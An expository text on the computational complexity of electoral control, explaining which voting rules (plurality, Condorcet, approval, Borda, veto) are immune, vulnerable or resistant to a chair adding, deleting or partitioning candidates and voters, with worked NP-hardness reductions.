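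The chair's options also depend on what counts as a tie-breaking rule. In some sports competitions that use Copeland scoring, organisers settle drawn matches before they add up the points. Suppose a, b and c all draw with one another. A fixed ranking of the three gives the top candidate two extra victories. If the chair may settle each match separately, a can beat b, b can beat c, and c can beat a, so each gets only one. Mattei and colleagues construct an election in which p wins only with such a cycle. Even with this freedom, control by breaking ties under Copeland is still in P.

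Even in an election without a chair, the winners can be defined as all candidates who would be elected under some sequence of tie-breaking decisions. This definition, known as parallel-universes tie-breaking, treats all candidates equally, whereas a fixed order, such as an alphabetical one, favours some over others. However, it can make finding the winners computationally hard. According to *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025), deciding whether a candidate wins under STV is NP-hard without a fixed tie-breaking order and in P with one. The same is true of ranked pairs, a rule that accepts head-to-head victories from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle.

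*Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) notes that some winner under the original version of ranked pairs can be found in polynomial time, since any way of breaking the ties produces one, but that deciding whether a given candidate can win is NP-complete. By contrast, the winners under River, a close relative of ranked pairs studied in *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025), can be found in polynomial time with parallel-universes tie-breaking.

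## Which control problems are easy and which are hard for plurality, Condorcet and approval voting?

Plurality is hard to control through the candidates but easy to control by adding or deleting voters. Under Condorcet and approval voting, the only hard problems are constructive ones in which the chair acts on the voters. The table gives the results that Hemaspaandra and colleagues compiled, including those of Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick for constructive control under plurality and Condorcet voting. The letters I, V and R stand for immune, vulnerable and resistant.

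| Action | Constructive, plurality | Constructive, Condorcet | Constructive, approval | Destructive, plurality | Destructive, Condorcet | Destructive, approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | R | I | I | R | V | V |
| Deleting candidates | R | V | V | R | I | I |
| Partition of candidates, TE | R | V | V | R | I | I |
| Partition of candidates, TP | R | V | I | R | I | I |
| Run-off partition of candidates, TE | R | V | V | R | I | I |
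| Run-off partition of candidates, TP | R | V | I | R | I | I |
| Adding voters | V | R | R | V | V | V |
| Deleting voters | V | R | R | V | V | V |
| Partition of voters, TE | V | R | R | V | V | V |
| Partition of voters, TP | R | R | R | R | V | V |

Plurality is not immune to any type of control in the table. Condorcet and approval voting are immune to constructive control by adding candidates and to destructive control by deleting or partitioning candidates.

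The tie rule changes the classification in two cases. Under plurality, control by partition of voters is easy with TE and hard with TP, whether the goal is constructive or destructive. Under approval voting, a constructive chair can sometimes succeed by partitioning the candidates with TE but never with TP.

The original table assumes the unique-winner model and lets the chair add any number of candidates. Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013) observe in *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* that the complexity results also hold in the nonunique-winner model, and they give the same results for adding a limited number of candidates. So in both winner models, every R in the table is NP-complete and every V or I is in P.

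However, whether a control problem is classified as V or I can differ between UW and NUW. Suppose p and a are the only candidates and one voter approves both. In NUW, p is a winner. The chair can put both candidates in the same first-round group, where they tie and, under TE, both drop out, so p no longer wins. Approval voting is therefore susceptible to this destructive partition in NUW but immune to it in UW.

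In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected their algorithm for one of the easy entries, destructive partition of voters under approval voting with TP, because it gave wrong answers in some elections. In their counterexample, two voters approve a and p, three approve b and p, one approves only a, and one approves a and b. Candidate p leads with five approvals to four each for a and b. The chair can group the first two voters with the one who approves only a, so that a wins that group by three to two and b wins the other by four to three. Because no voter approved only b, the old algorithm classified control as impossible. The corrected algorithm still runs in polynomial time, so the table is unchanged.

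### Why voter control is easy under plurality

A plurality ballot gives one point to one candidate, so the chair can work out the effect of each added or deleted voter separately. Candidate x's score, s(x), is the number of voters who rank x first.

To elect p by adding voters, the chair needs enough unregistered voters who rank p first, and a limit k that is high enough to add them. If d is the strongest rival, the number needed in UW is

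max(0, s(d) − s(p) + 1).

When deleting voters, the chair has to bring every rival below p. Deleting p's own supporters cannot help, and deleting a supporter of one rival does nothing to the others. The smallest number of deletions is therefore a sum over all the rivals d:

Σ max(0, s(d) − s(p) + 1).

This assumes that at least one voter ranks p first, since otherwise p cannot win alone. If p has three first places and its rivals a, b and c have five, three and one, the chair must delete three of a's supporters and one of b's. In NUW a tie is enough, so the "+ 1" disappears from both formulas and the chair needs to delete only two of a's supporters.

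Faliszewski and colleagues reach the same total with a greedy algorithm that repeatedly deletes a supporter of whichever rival is leading. If the chair may both add and delete voters, with a separate limit for each, their algorithm first adds as many of p's supporters as possible and then starts deleting.

A destructive chair needs only one rival to catch up with p. To stop p from winning alone by adding voters, the chair picks the rival d with the smallest gap s(p) − s(d) among those with at least that many unregistered supporters. To do so by deleting voters, the chair takes the runner-up d and removes s(p) − s(d) of p's supporters.

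### Why adding voters is hard under approval voting

An approval ballot can give points to several candidates, so a new voter who approves p may also approve some of p's rivals. The chair therefore has to find a group of voters who approve p but do not together give any one rival too many points.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues prove that this is hard with a reduction from Exact Cover by Three-Sets, a standard NP-complete problem. Given a set of 3m elements and a list of three-element sets, the problem is to decide whether some m of the listed sets together contain every element exactly once. For example, the problem could be to decide whether nine people can split into three trios, given a list of the trios who are willing to work together.

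The reduction turns each element into a candidate and adds the distinguished candidate p. For m of at least 2, the rest of the election is as follows:

- There are m − 2 registered voters, who approve every element and disapprove of p.
- For each three-element set there is one unregistered voter, who approves p and the three elements of that set.
- The chair may add at most m voters.

If an exact cover exists, the chair adds the m voters who correspond to its sets. Candidate p then has m approvals. Each element has m − 2 approvals from the registered voters and one from the new voters, for a total of m − 1, so p is the only winner.

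For the other direction, suppose the chair has made p the only winner. The chair must then have added exactly m voters. With no new voters, p has no approvals and cannot win alone. With between 1 and m − 1 new voters, p has at most m − 1 approvals, and any element that a new voter approves has at least (m − 2) + 1 = m − 1 approvals, so p cannot win alone.

With m new voters, p has m approvals, so each element can have gained at most one. The new voters gave 3m approvals to the 3m elements, so each element gained exactly one. The new voters' sets therefore form an exact cover.

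In the example with nine people, m is 3 and there is one registered voter. Adding the voters for {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} gives p three approvals and each element two. If the chair replaces {4, 5, 6} with {3, 4, 5}, element 3 also gets three approvals and ties with p.

The proof also works for NUW if there are m − 1 registered voters instead of m − 2. Every element then has one more approval, and p ties for first place if and only if the chair has found an exact cover.

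The proof for deleting voters uses the same covering problem. Suppose there are n sets, and each element b belongs to f(b) of them. For each set, one voter approves that set's three elements but not p. Another n voters approve p, and for each b, n − f(b) of them also approve b. Every candidate then has n approvals, and the chair may delete at most m voters.

Deleting a voter who approves p never helps, because p loses a point and no rival loses more than one. The chair therefore deletes voters who correspond to sets, and p wins alone only if every element loses at least one approval. Because m or fewer sets of three can cover all 3m elements only if they do not overlap, the chair again needs an exact cover.

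### Voter control under Condorcet voting

Under Condorcet voting, p has to beat every rival head to head, and a voter who helps p against one rival may hurt p against another. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that constructive control by adding voters is NP-complete. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues adapted the earlier reduction so that it works even when the chair may add any number of voters (*Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, 2025).

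The adapted reduction also starts from an exact-cover problem with 3m elements, where m is at least 3. The candidates are the elements, p and one extra candidate, c. In the ballots below, "elements" stands for all the elements in some fixed order:

- m − 1 registered voters rank elements > p > c.
- Two registered voters rank p > c > elements.
- For each set, one unregistered voter ranks its three elements > c > p > the other elements.

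All m + 1 registered voters prefer p to c, and every unregistered voter prefers c to p. The chair can therefore add at most m voters if p is still to beat c, so candidate c replaces an explicit limit on the number of added voters.

Against each element, p starts m − 3 votes behind. If the chair adds j voters and g of them rank a particular element above p, then p's margin over that element is

j − 2g − (m − 3).

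If j = m, the margin is 3 − 2g, which is positive only if g is 0 or 1. If the chair adds fewer voters, p does not beat any element that appears in an added set, and if the chair adds none, p does not beat any element. So the chair must add exactly m voters, and no element may appear in more than one of their sets. As before, this is possible only if there is an exact cover. Conversely, adding the voters for an exact cover makes p beat every other candidate by one vote.

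The problem with unlimited deletion is NP-complete. If some voter ranks p first, the chair can delete everyone else, but there may be no such voter, and deleting all the voters leaves nobody with a majority over anybody. Bui and colleagues prove NP-completeness by a reduction from Hitting Set. In that problem, we have some elements, a list of sets of those elements, and a number k, and we ask whether k or fewer elements can include at least one from every set. For instance, we might want to choose k people so that every committee has a member among them.

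Their election has p, a candidate for each set, k + 1 candidates d₁, …, dₖ₊₁, and one candidate e. The voters are as follows:

- Voter x₁ ranks all the sets > every d except d₁ > p > d₁ > e.
- For each i from 2 to k + 1, voter xᵢ ranks every d except dᵢ > p > dᵢ > e > all the sets.
- For each element b, voter y_b ranks the sets without b > e > p > every d > the sets with b.

The chair must keep every x voter. If xᵢ leaves, each remaining voter ranks p between dᵢ and e, so every voter who prefers p to one of them prefers the other to p, and p cannot beat both. With all k + 1 of the x voters kept, p beats e only if at most k of the y voters remain, and beats every d only if at least k remain. The chair must therefore keep exactly k of the y voters.

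Among the x voters, p leads each set candidate by k − 1 votes. If h of the k remaining y voters correspond to elements of a candidate's set, p's final margin over that candidate is (k − 1) + h − (k − h) = 2h − 1. So p beats a set candidate exactly when the chair has kept a voter for at least one element of its set. The chair therefore succeeds exactly when the elements corresponding to the k remaining y voters form a hitting set.

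Destructive voter control is easy under both Condorcet and approval voting, because the chair can consider each rival of the targeted candidate p separately, and trying them all takes polynomial time. Under Condorcet voting, the chair calculates p's lead over each rival d, then adds enough voters who prefer d to p, or deletes enough who prefer p to d, to produce a tie. Under approval voting, the chair adds voters who approve d but not p, or deletes voters who approve p but not d.

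### How spoiler candidates make plurality hard to control

Under plurality, a new candidate can take votes from p as well as from p's rivals. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this to encode Hitting Set in an election between two main candidates, c and w. Each element is a possible spoiler, which takes votes from c for every set that contains it but also takes two votes from w. To make w beat c, the chair needs a few spoilers that together hit every set.

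Suppose there are q elements and n sets, and we want a hitting set of size at most k. The right-hand column gives the numbers for a small instance with elements 1, 2 and 3, sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, and k = 1.

| Ballot | Number of voters | In the small instance |
|---|---|---|
| c > w > the rest | 2(q − k) + 2n(k + 1) + 4 | 16 |
| w > c > the rest | 2n(k + 1) + 5 | 13 |
| For each set: its elements > c > the rest | 2(k + 1) | 4 for each set |
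| For each element b: b > w > the rest | 2 | 2 for each element |

Without spoilers, c beats w by 24 to 19 in the small instance. The chair's choices then have these effects:

| Spoilers added | Sets not hit | Votes for c | Votes for w | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 24 | 19 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 17 | c |
| 2 | 0 | 16 | 17 | w |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 16 | 15 | c |

Element 2 hits both sets on its own, so adding it makes c lose eight votes and w lose only two. Elements 1 and 3 together also hit both sets, but adding them makes w lose four votes, which is too many.

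In general, if the chair adds t spoilers and they miss ℓ sets, then

votes for w − votes for c = 1 + 2(k − t) − 2(k + 1)ℓ.

If the added candidates miss even one set, the result is at most −1 and c wins. If they miss none, w wins exactly when t is at most k. The spoilers never get as many votes as w or the winner, so w wins exactly when the chair has added a hitting set of size at most k.

The same election covers both goals, with p = w for constructive control and p = c for destructive control. It also covers both winner models, because the margin between w and c is always odd, so they never tie. It covers the cases with and without a limit of k spoilers too, because adding more than k never achieves the chair's goal.

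For destructive control by deleting candidates, all the elements are candidates from the start, p is c, and the chair may delete q − k candidates. The chair succeeds by deleting all the elements except a hitting set of size k. Bui and colleagues note that the problem stays NP-complete without the limit on deletions. The same election, again with p = c, can be used to prove that destructive control by partition of candidates is hard. The chair puts c, w and a hitting set in the first group, where w wins and c is eliminated. Since c never ties for first place in either group, the proof works with both TE and TP.

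Constructive control by deleting candidates needs a different election, because a chair who wants w to win could simply delete c. A construction by Bui and colleagues makes that kind of shortcut too expensive. Its simplest case uses the problem of finding t mutual friends in a network of n people, with t at least 2. Let g = t(t − 1)/2, the number of pairs in a group of t, and let N be the largest number of friends that anyone has. The candidates are p, the n people, and n + 1 "buffer" candidates. The ballots are as follows:

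- For each pair of friends, one voter ranks those two first and p third.
- N voters rank p first.
- g − 1 + N voters rank all the buffers first, in the same order, and p last.

The chair may delete t candidates, which is too few to remove all the buffers, so the top remaining buffer gets g − 1 + N votes. Candidate p has N votes and gains one for each pair of friends whom the chair deletes together. To win, p needs g such pairs, and t deletions can provide that many only if the t people deleted are all friends with one another. Deleting such a group makes p win, because nobody left in the network has more than N votes.

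### Why the same actions are easy under Condorcet and approval voting

Adding or deleting a candidate does not change the other candidates' approval counts or their head-to-head results against each other. The chair can therefore judge each candidate separately, without looking for combinations of spoilers.

To make p the only winner by deleting candidates under approval voting, the chair has to delete every rival with at least as many approvals as p. Under Condorcet voting, it means deleting every rival who ties or beats p head to head. If the chair can delete at most k candidates, control is possible in either system exactly when there are at most k such rivals.

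In destructive control by adding candidates, the chair needs only one spoiler to stop p from being the only winner. The chair looks for a candidate with at least as many approvals as p under approval voting, or one who ties or beats p head to head under Condorcet voting. If no available candidate meets the condition, p stays the only winner no matter how many are added.

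## Is preventing a victory easier than securing one?

Deciding whether the chair can stop p from winning is usually no harder than deciding whether the chair can make another candidate win, because the destructive question can be split into one constructive question for each rival. Conitzer and Sandholm made this argument for manipulation in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues applied it to control. The argument compares only running times, not whether the chair can ever succeed. Under some rules, a chair can sometimes make a candidate win but can never stop one from winning.

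### One constructive question for each rival

Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a voting rule strongly voiced if it elects at least one candidate whenever anyone is running. Plurality, veto, Borda and approval voting are strongly voiced, but Condorcet voting is not. Under a strongly voiced rule, if the set of winners is anything other than {p}, it must contain a rival of p. Therefore:

p is not the only winner if and only if some rival of p wins, alone or tied.

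The chair can stop p from being the only winner exactly when the chair can make at least one rival a winner. With m candidates, we can therefore solve the destructive problem by solving the constructive problem m − 1 times, once for each rival. So if the constructive problem is in P, the destructive problem is too, and if the destructive problem is NP-hard, the constructive problem cannot be in P unless P = NP.

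The destructive question here uses the unique-winner model (UW), while the constructive questions use the nonunique-winner model (NUW). The opposite pairing fails. Suppose two voters rank a first, two rank b first and one ranks p first in a plurality election, and the chair may not change anything (k = 0). Then p is not a winner, so the destructive answer in NUW is yes. But a and b tie, so neither wins alone and both constructive answers in UW are no.

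This reduction relies on the answers to several questions about each instance, so it does not show that the two problems are the same. Chavrimootoo and colleagues prove that a constructive control type and a destructive one are never the same problem.

### Adding, partitioning and deleting candidates

When the chair adds candidates, the rival who catches up with p may be a spoiler, but in the constructive problem the distinguished candidate is already running. So for each spoiler d, we add d first and then ask whether d can win if the chair may add at most k − 1 others.

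Partition with ties-eliminate (TE) can leave the final round empty, so that nobody wins even under a strongly voiced rule. In the earlier example of partition of voters under plurality, with two votes a > b > c, one vote b > a > c and one vote c > a > b, the chair can stop a from winning by creating a tie in each group, so the destructive answer is yes. The constructive answers for b and c are both no, even if a joint win is enough. Each has only one supporter and advances only if that supporter is alone in a group, but a then wins the other group and the final. The general form of the argument therefore also includes the question of whether the chair can bring about an election without winners.

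The reduction does not carry over directly to deleting candidates, because a destructive chair may not delete p, but a constructive chair who supports one of p's rivals may. In the earlier plurality election with two votes a > b > c, one vote a > c > b and one vote b > c > a, deleting a makes b win, so the constructive answer for b is yes. But the destructive answer for a is no, because a beats any rivals who remain. The reduction works only if the constructive chair must also keep p in the race, which the standard constructive problem does not require.

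Without a limit on deletions, the destructive problem can be harder than the constructive one. Bui and colleagues showed that it stays NP-complete under plurality. The constructive problem is easy because a chair who wants p to win can delete all of p's rivals.

### Why stopping p is often much easier

Chen and colleagues compiled a table of results for adding and deleting under four voting rules. In every settled case, the destructive problem is no harder than the constructive one. The gap is widest for Borda, where all five constructive problems are NP-hard and all five destructive ones are in P.

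Borda scores explain how this can happen. Let N(x, y) be the number of voters who rank x above y. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of these numbers over all the other candidates, so p's lead over a rival d is

N(p, d) − N(d, p) + Σ [N(p, x) − N(d, x)],

where the sum runs over every other candidate x. Each x contributes a fixed amount to p's lead over d, whoever else is running. A destructive chair can therefore choose a rival d, delete up to k candidates who contribute most to p's lead, and check whether d has caught up. If not, the chair tries the next rival.

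Suppose that three voters rank d > p > x and two rank p > x > d. Candidate p wins with 7 points to d's 6 and x's 2. All five voters prefer p to x, but only three prefer d to x, so x's presence gives p two more points than it gives d. If the chair deletes x, d beats p by three to two.

A constructive chair has to find one set of deletions that puts p level with or ahead of every rival. Deleting a candidate may help p against one rival and hurt p against another, so the chair has to consider combinations of deletions.

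Conitzer and Sandholm found a similar gap for manipulation by a coalition whose votes have different weights. Under Borda, the constructive problem is NP-complete with three candidates. The destructive problem is in P because the coalition can try each rival in turn, ranking that rival first and the target last. This method works for any rule that gives candidates scores, provided moving up in a vote never lowers a candidate's score and the winner is easy to compute. It does not work for single transferable vote, under which destructive manipulation is NP-complete with four candidates.

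In the experiments reported in *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012), the destructive problems were also much easier in practice than their constructive counterparts.

### When the chair can elect but not stop

Under Condorcet voting, a chair can sometimes make a candidate p win by deleting or partitioning candidates, and can quickly work out how. But the same actions can never stop a Condorcet winner from winning. These results seem contradictory, since making one candidate win should mean another loses.

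Partition can secure a victory because the election may have no winner to begin with. If three voters rank the candidates a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, nobody wins. A chair who wants a to win can put b and c in a first-round group. Candidate b beats c and then loses to a, both by two to one, so a wins without any other candidate being deprived of a victory. If there had been a Condorcet winner, that candidate would have won under any partition, because they would have beaten every opponent they faced in either round.

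By deleting candidates, the chair can make p win even if another candidate was the Condorcet winner, but only if the chair deletes that candidate. A destructive chair is not allowed to delete the candidate it wants to defeat.

Approval voting always has a winner, but in UW a tie for first place has the same effect as having no winner. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give an example with two voters. One approves a, b and c, and the other approves only a and b. The chair puts a and b in one first-round group, where they tie and are eliminated under TE, so c wins. The chair has not stopped a unique winner, because a and b were already tied for first place.

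These cases are consistent with the reduction, which only limits how long it takes to answer the destructive question, because that question is easy to answer under these immune rules.

For each of the seven basic actions, Condorcet voting is vulnerable to control for exactly one of the two goals.

### Running an attack backwards

In each of the four rows, a voting rule is susceptible to the constructive attack if and only if it is susceptible to the destructive one.

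| Constructive control by | Destructive control by |
|---|---|
| Adding candidates | Deleting candidates |
| Deleting candidates | Adding candidates |
| Adding voters | Deleting voters |
| Deleting voters | Adding voters |

Hemaspaandra and colleagues call these dualities easy to see and omit the proof, which reverses the control action. Suppose that adding some candidates makes p the only winner when p was not before. Then deleting the same candidates from the larger election stops p from being the only winner. The other cases work the same way.

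The eleven-voter plurality election illustrates the second row. Deleting c breaks the tie between a and b, and a wins. If only a and b are running at first, a destructive chair can create the tie by adding c, so that a no longer wins alone.

The dualities do not preserve complexity. Under Condorcet voting, constructive control by adding voters is NP-complete, while destructive control by deleting voters is in P. Reversing a successful attack gives a successful attack on a different election, but this does not help the chair find an attack on the current one.

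The dualities do show that some kinds of immunity are impossible for any rule that always elects an unopposed candidate. In any two-candidate election, at least one candidate is not the sole winner. Under such a rule, the chair can make that candidate the sole winner by deleting the other. Every such rule is therefore susceptible to constructive control by deleting candidates and, by the second duality, to destructive control by adding them.

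*Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* shows that if a rule ignores candidates' names and is immune to constructive control by deleting candidates, it can never produce a unique winner. Suppose that c is the unique winner of some election under such a rule. Renaming the candidates gives a copy of the election in which d is the unique winner, and joining each ballot to its copy combines the two into one election. At least one of c and d is not the unique winner of the combined election. If it is c, deleting all the candidates in d's half makes c the unique winner, so the rule is not immune. The same argument applies to d.

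### WARP and unique-WARP

Two properties of voting rules determine whether some of these attacks are possible. Both concern what happens when candidates leave and the votes otherwise stay the same:

- **WARP**, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if p is a winner among some candidates, p is also a winner in every smaller field that includes p.
- **Unique-WARP**: if p is the only winner among some candidates, p is also the only winner in every smaller field that includes p.

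Newer papers call these conditions Property α and Unique-α. *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (2022) notes that WARP and Property α are not strictly equivalent, although papers on control have used the name WARP for the condition above.

Approval and Condorcet voting satisfy both WARP and unique-WARP, because removing a rival does not change anyone else's approvals or head-to-head results. Neither property implies the other. Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe an artificial rule under which everyone wins if at least two candidates run and nobody wins otherwise. This rule violates WARP but satisfies unique-WARP because it never produces a unique winner. A rule that elects the approval winners when there are three or more candidates, and everyone when there are fewer, satisfies WARP but violates unique-WARP.

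In UW, unique-WARP makes a rule immune to several types of control:

- **Constructive control by adding candidates.** Suppose that p is the only winner after the chair adds some candidates. The original field is smaller and includes p, so p was already the only winner.
- **Destructive control by deleting candidates.** If p is the only winner, p remains the only winner whichever rivals the chair deletes.
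- **Destructive control by partition or run-off partition of candidates.** If p is the only winner of the full election, p also wins any first-round group alone and so advances under both tie rules. The final is another smaller field that includes p, so p wins it alone.

The last argument does not apply to partition of voters, because each group contains only some of the votes. Condorcet voting, for example, satisfies unique-WARP but is vulnerable to destructive control by partition of voters.

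Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick made the observation about adding candidates in 1992, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues added the destructive results. Fitzsimmons and colleagues later pointed out that the link with deletion works in both directions. A rule satisfies unique-WARP if and only if it is immune to destructive control by deleting candidates in UW. The same is true of WARP in NUW. In each case the two definitions state the same condition, that if p wins, p still wins after rivals are deleted. Immunity to constructive control by adding candidates is also equivalent to unique-WARP in UW and to WARP in NUW.

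Constructive control by partition is still possible under Unique-WARP, as the approval example with two voters shows, but Unique-WARP can make the chair's problem easy. Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that for run-off partition with TE in NUW, the chair needs to test only the split that puts p alone in one group and all other candidates in the other.

Suppose that this split fails. If p does not win even as the only candidate, unique-WARP implies that p can never win a group alone, so p never reaches a final. Otherwise p reaches the final and fails to win it, so some rival r must have won the other group alone. Now consider any other split:

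- If r is in p's group, p cannot win that group alone, because unique-WARP would then make p the only winner against r.
- If r is in the other group, r wins it alone, because that group is part of the field that r has already won. Then p meets r in the final and again fails to win.

The same split is enough for partition of candidates with TE if the rule satisfies both WARP and unique-WARP. Unique-WARP alone is not enough. For example, suppose a and p are running under an artificial rule that elects everyone from a field of two or more and nobody from a smaller field. If a is alone in the first-round group, a is eliminated and p is the only finalist, so nobody wins. If the first-round group is empty, a and p both go straight to the final and both win.

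### Why plurality has neither protection

Plurality violates both properties. The seven-vote election that illustrated partition of candidates has three votes c > a > b > d, two votes a > d > b > c and two votes b > d > a > c. Candidate c is the sole winner, but loses to a if b and d leave. Plurality is therefore susceptible to destructive control by deleting candidates and to constructive control by adding them.

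Violating the two properties does not by itself make control hard. Borda violates both, as the election with p, d and x shows. Yet destructive control by adding or deleting candidates is easy under Borda, because each candidate changes p's lead over a given rival by a fixed amount, regardless of the other candidates. Under plurality, the effect of deleting a candidate depends on who else is running. If only b leaves the seven-vote election, b's two votes go to d, and c still wins. If only d leaves, no voter's first choice changes, and c still wins. If both leave, b's votes go to a, and c loses.

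The chair may therefore have to search for a combination of candidates even when the goal is only to stop p from winning. The Hitting Set reduction relies on this, and candidate control under plurality is hard both for securing a victory and for preventing one.

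## Why can a change of tie rule change the complexity?

The tie rule determines how many candidates can leave each first-round group, and so how many possible finals the chair has to consider. In partition of voters with 40 candidates, ties-eliminate (TE) lets each group send at most one candidate to the final, so only 821 finals are possible: one with no candidates, 40 with one and 780 with two. Under ties-promote (TP), any set of candidates might tie and advance together, so more than a trillion finals are possible.

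Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this difference to explain informally why partition of voters under plurality is in P with TE but NP-complete with TP, for both goals. Earlier papers had suggested that how ties are handled hardly mattered.

### Plurality with TE: counting is enough

As before, s(x) is the number of voters who rank x first. Suppose there are at least two candidates and the chair wants p to win alone. To reach the final under TE, p has to win one of the groups alone, so at least one voter must rank p first. There are then three possibilities for the other group:

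1. Candidate p wins it too, or ties for first place there. Then p has more first places than any rival in one group and at least as many in the other, so p was already the only winner. The chair can simply keep all the voters together.
2. A rival d wins it alone. Then p meets d in the final and has to beat d head to head. The chair puts all of p's supporters in the first group and all of d's in the second. Any other candidate e can have up to s(p) − 1 supporters in the first group and s(d) − 1 in the second without upsetting either result. A suitable split therefore exists exactly when s(e) ≤ s(p) + s(d) − 2 for every such e.
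3. Two rivals, d and e, tie for first place there, perhaps with others but not with p. Nobody leaves that group, and p wins the final unopposed. If d has no more supporters than e, the chair puts all of d's supporters in the second group with an equal number of e's. A suitable split exists exactly when s(f) ≤ s(p) + s(d) − 1 for every rival f.

The algorithm checks the first possibility, then tries every rival d for the second and every pair of rivals for the third. This takes polynomial time, and any successful test also shows the chair where to put each voter. In the nonunique-winner model (NUW), the only change is that p may tie with d in the final.

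Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that some of these loops could be shortened, but they keep them so that the proof is easier to follow. With three or more candidates, the conditions in fact depend only on p's two strongest rivals, r₁ and r₂, with s(r₁) ≥ s(r₂). If p has at least one first place, the chair can succeed exactly when

s(r₁) − s(r₂) < s(p), or p beats r₁ head to head.

If the first condition holds, the chair can make r₁ and r₂ tie. If only the second condition holds, the chair separates p's supporters from everyone else, so r₁ wins the other group alone and loses the final to p. If neither condition holds, r₁ has at least s(p) more supporters than any other rival. Whenever p wins a group alone, r₁ has enough supporters left to win the other group alone, and p cannot beat r₁ in the final.

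Suppose that a has nine first places, b has seven, d has four and p has three. The gap between a and b is two, which is less than three, so the chair can make p win:

| Group | Supporters of p | Supporters of a | Supporters of b | Supporters of d | Who advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | p |
| Second | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4 | Nobody |

Candidate p wins with the first-place support of three voters out of 23, and the voters' lower preferences make no difference.

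The destructive problem can also be solved by counting votes. If p is not already the only winner, the chair keeps all the voters in one group, and TE eliminates p. Otherwise, let d and e be p's two strongest rivals. If s(p) ≤ s(d) + s(e), the chair puts d's supporters in one group with an equal number of p's supporters, and everyone else in the other. Candidate p ties with d in the first group and has no more votes than e in the second, so p does not reach the final.

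If s(p) is larger than that sum, p wins at least one group alone under any split, because no two rivals together have enough supporters to match p in both groups. The chair can then stop p only in the final, which requires a rival whom at least one voter ranks first and who at least ties with p head to head. The chair puts that rival's supporters in their own group, and p wins the other group but not the final. In NUW, the rival has to beat p head to head.

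### Plurality with TP: a tie can select any set of finalists

For TP, Hemaspaandra and colleagues reuse the election from the Hitting Set reduction for adding spoiler candidates. Its candidates are c, w and one candidate for each element. If c and w both run, w beats c exactly when the elements in the race form a hitting set of size at most k. The chair chooses those elements directly when adding or deleting candidates, and can choose them in partition of voters by creating a tie.

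The chair forms a small group with one voter who ranks w first and, for each element the chair wants in the final, one voter who ranks that element first. Each of these candidates gets one vote, so they all tie and TP promotes them all. The remaining voters form the other group, where c wins.

For the proof to work, the chair must have no easier way of defeating c, such as eliminating c in the first round. Hemaspaandra and colleagues therefore start from a restricted version of Hitting Set in which the number of elements, q, is large compared with the number of sets, n:

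n(k + 1) + 1 ≤ q − k.

This version is still NP-complete, because we can pad any instance that has no empty sets and more than k elements. We give each set k + 1 new elements that no other set contains. A new element hits only one set, and any original element of that set hits it too, so the padding does not change the answer.

The earlier small instance had the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} and k = 1. After padding, the sets are {1, 2, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6, 7}, and the election has 59 voters:

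| Ballot | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| c > w > the rest | 24 |
| w > c > the rest | 13 |
| For each set: its elements in numerical order > c > the rest | 4 for each set |
| For each element b: b > w > the rest | 2 for each element |

When all the candidates run, c has 24 first places, w has 13, elements 1 and 2 have six each, and the other elements have two each.

Under TP, the chair can keep c out of the final only if some rival gets more votes than c in each group. These would have to be two different rivals, because c has the most votes overall. Together they would need at least 26 supporters, but the two strongest rivals have only 19. The restriction on q, n and k guarantees a similar shortfall in every election that the reduction produces.

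So c always reaches the final, and the result depends on who else does:

| Elements that tie with w in the small group | Votes for c in the final | Votes for w in the final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 27 | c |
| 1 | 28 | 25 | c |
| 2 | 24 | 25 | w |
| 1 and 3 | 24 | 23 | c |

Element 2 is the only hitting set of size one, and it is the only single element that makes w win. In general, a hitting set of size at most k gives the chair a split that makes w the only winner. Conversely, suppose some split stops c from winning alone. Element candidates always have fewer votes than c, so w must be in the final with at least as many votes as c. By the earlier calculation, the elements in the final then form a hitting set of size at most k.

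As with adding candidates, the same election therefore proves hardness for both goals and in both winner models.

Under TE, the chair cannot succeed with these 59 voters. The tie in the small group eliminates both w and element 2, leaving c alone in the final. No other split works, because c has more first-place votes than its two strongest rivals combined and beats every rival head to head.

Veto follows the same pattern. *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* (Maushagen and Rothe, 2016) gives an even shorter algorithm for TE. With at least three candidates, a destructive chair always succeeds, and a constructive chair puts everyone who ranks p last in one group. Nobody in that group ranks any other candidate last, so p's rivals all tie and are eliminated. Nobody in the other group ranks p last, so p wins it alone if every rival is last on at least one ballot.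 If some rival is never last, that rival gets the maximum score in every group and no split can work.

Maushagen and Rothe prove in *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* that, with TP, both problems are NP-complete in both winner models. Their reduction also selects the finalists through a tie. One group contains a single vote against each candidate the chair wants to leave out, and all the other candidates tie with the maximum score.

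### Approval voting: from possible to impossible

Under approval voting, the tie rule can determine whether a constructive chair can ever make the preferred candidate, p, win by partitioning the candidates. Suppose three voters all approve a and b, and only two of them also approve p. The chair puts a and b in one group, so p is either alone in the other group or has a bye to the final.

With TE, the tie eliminates both a and b, so p wins unopposed. With TP, both advance and beat p by three approvals to two.

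In the unique-winner model (UW), the TE algorithm of Hemaspaandra and colleagues only checks the highest score. If p is not already the only winner, control is possible exactly when at least two rivals share that score. The chair puts all of p's rivals in one group, where the tie for first place eliminates them all, so p can win even with no approvals. If a had one more approval than b in the example, a would win any group it was in, and the chair could not make p win.

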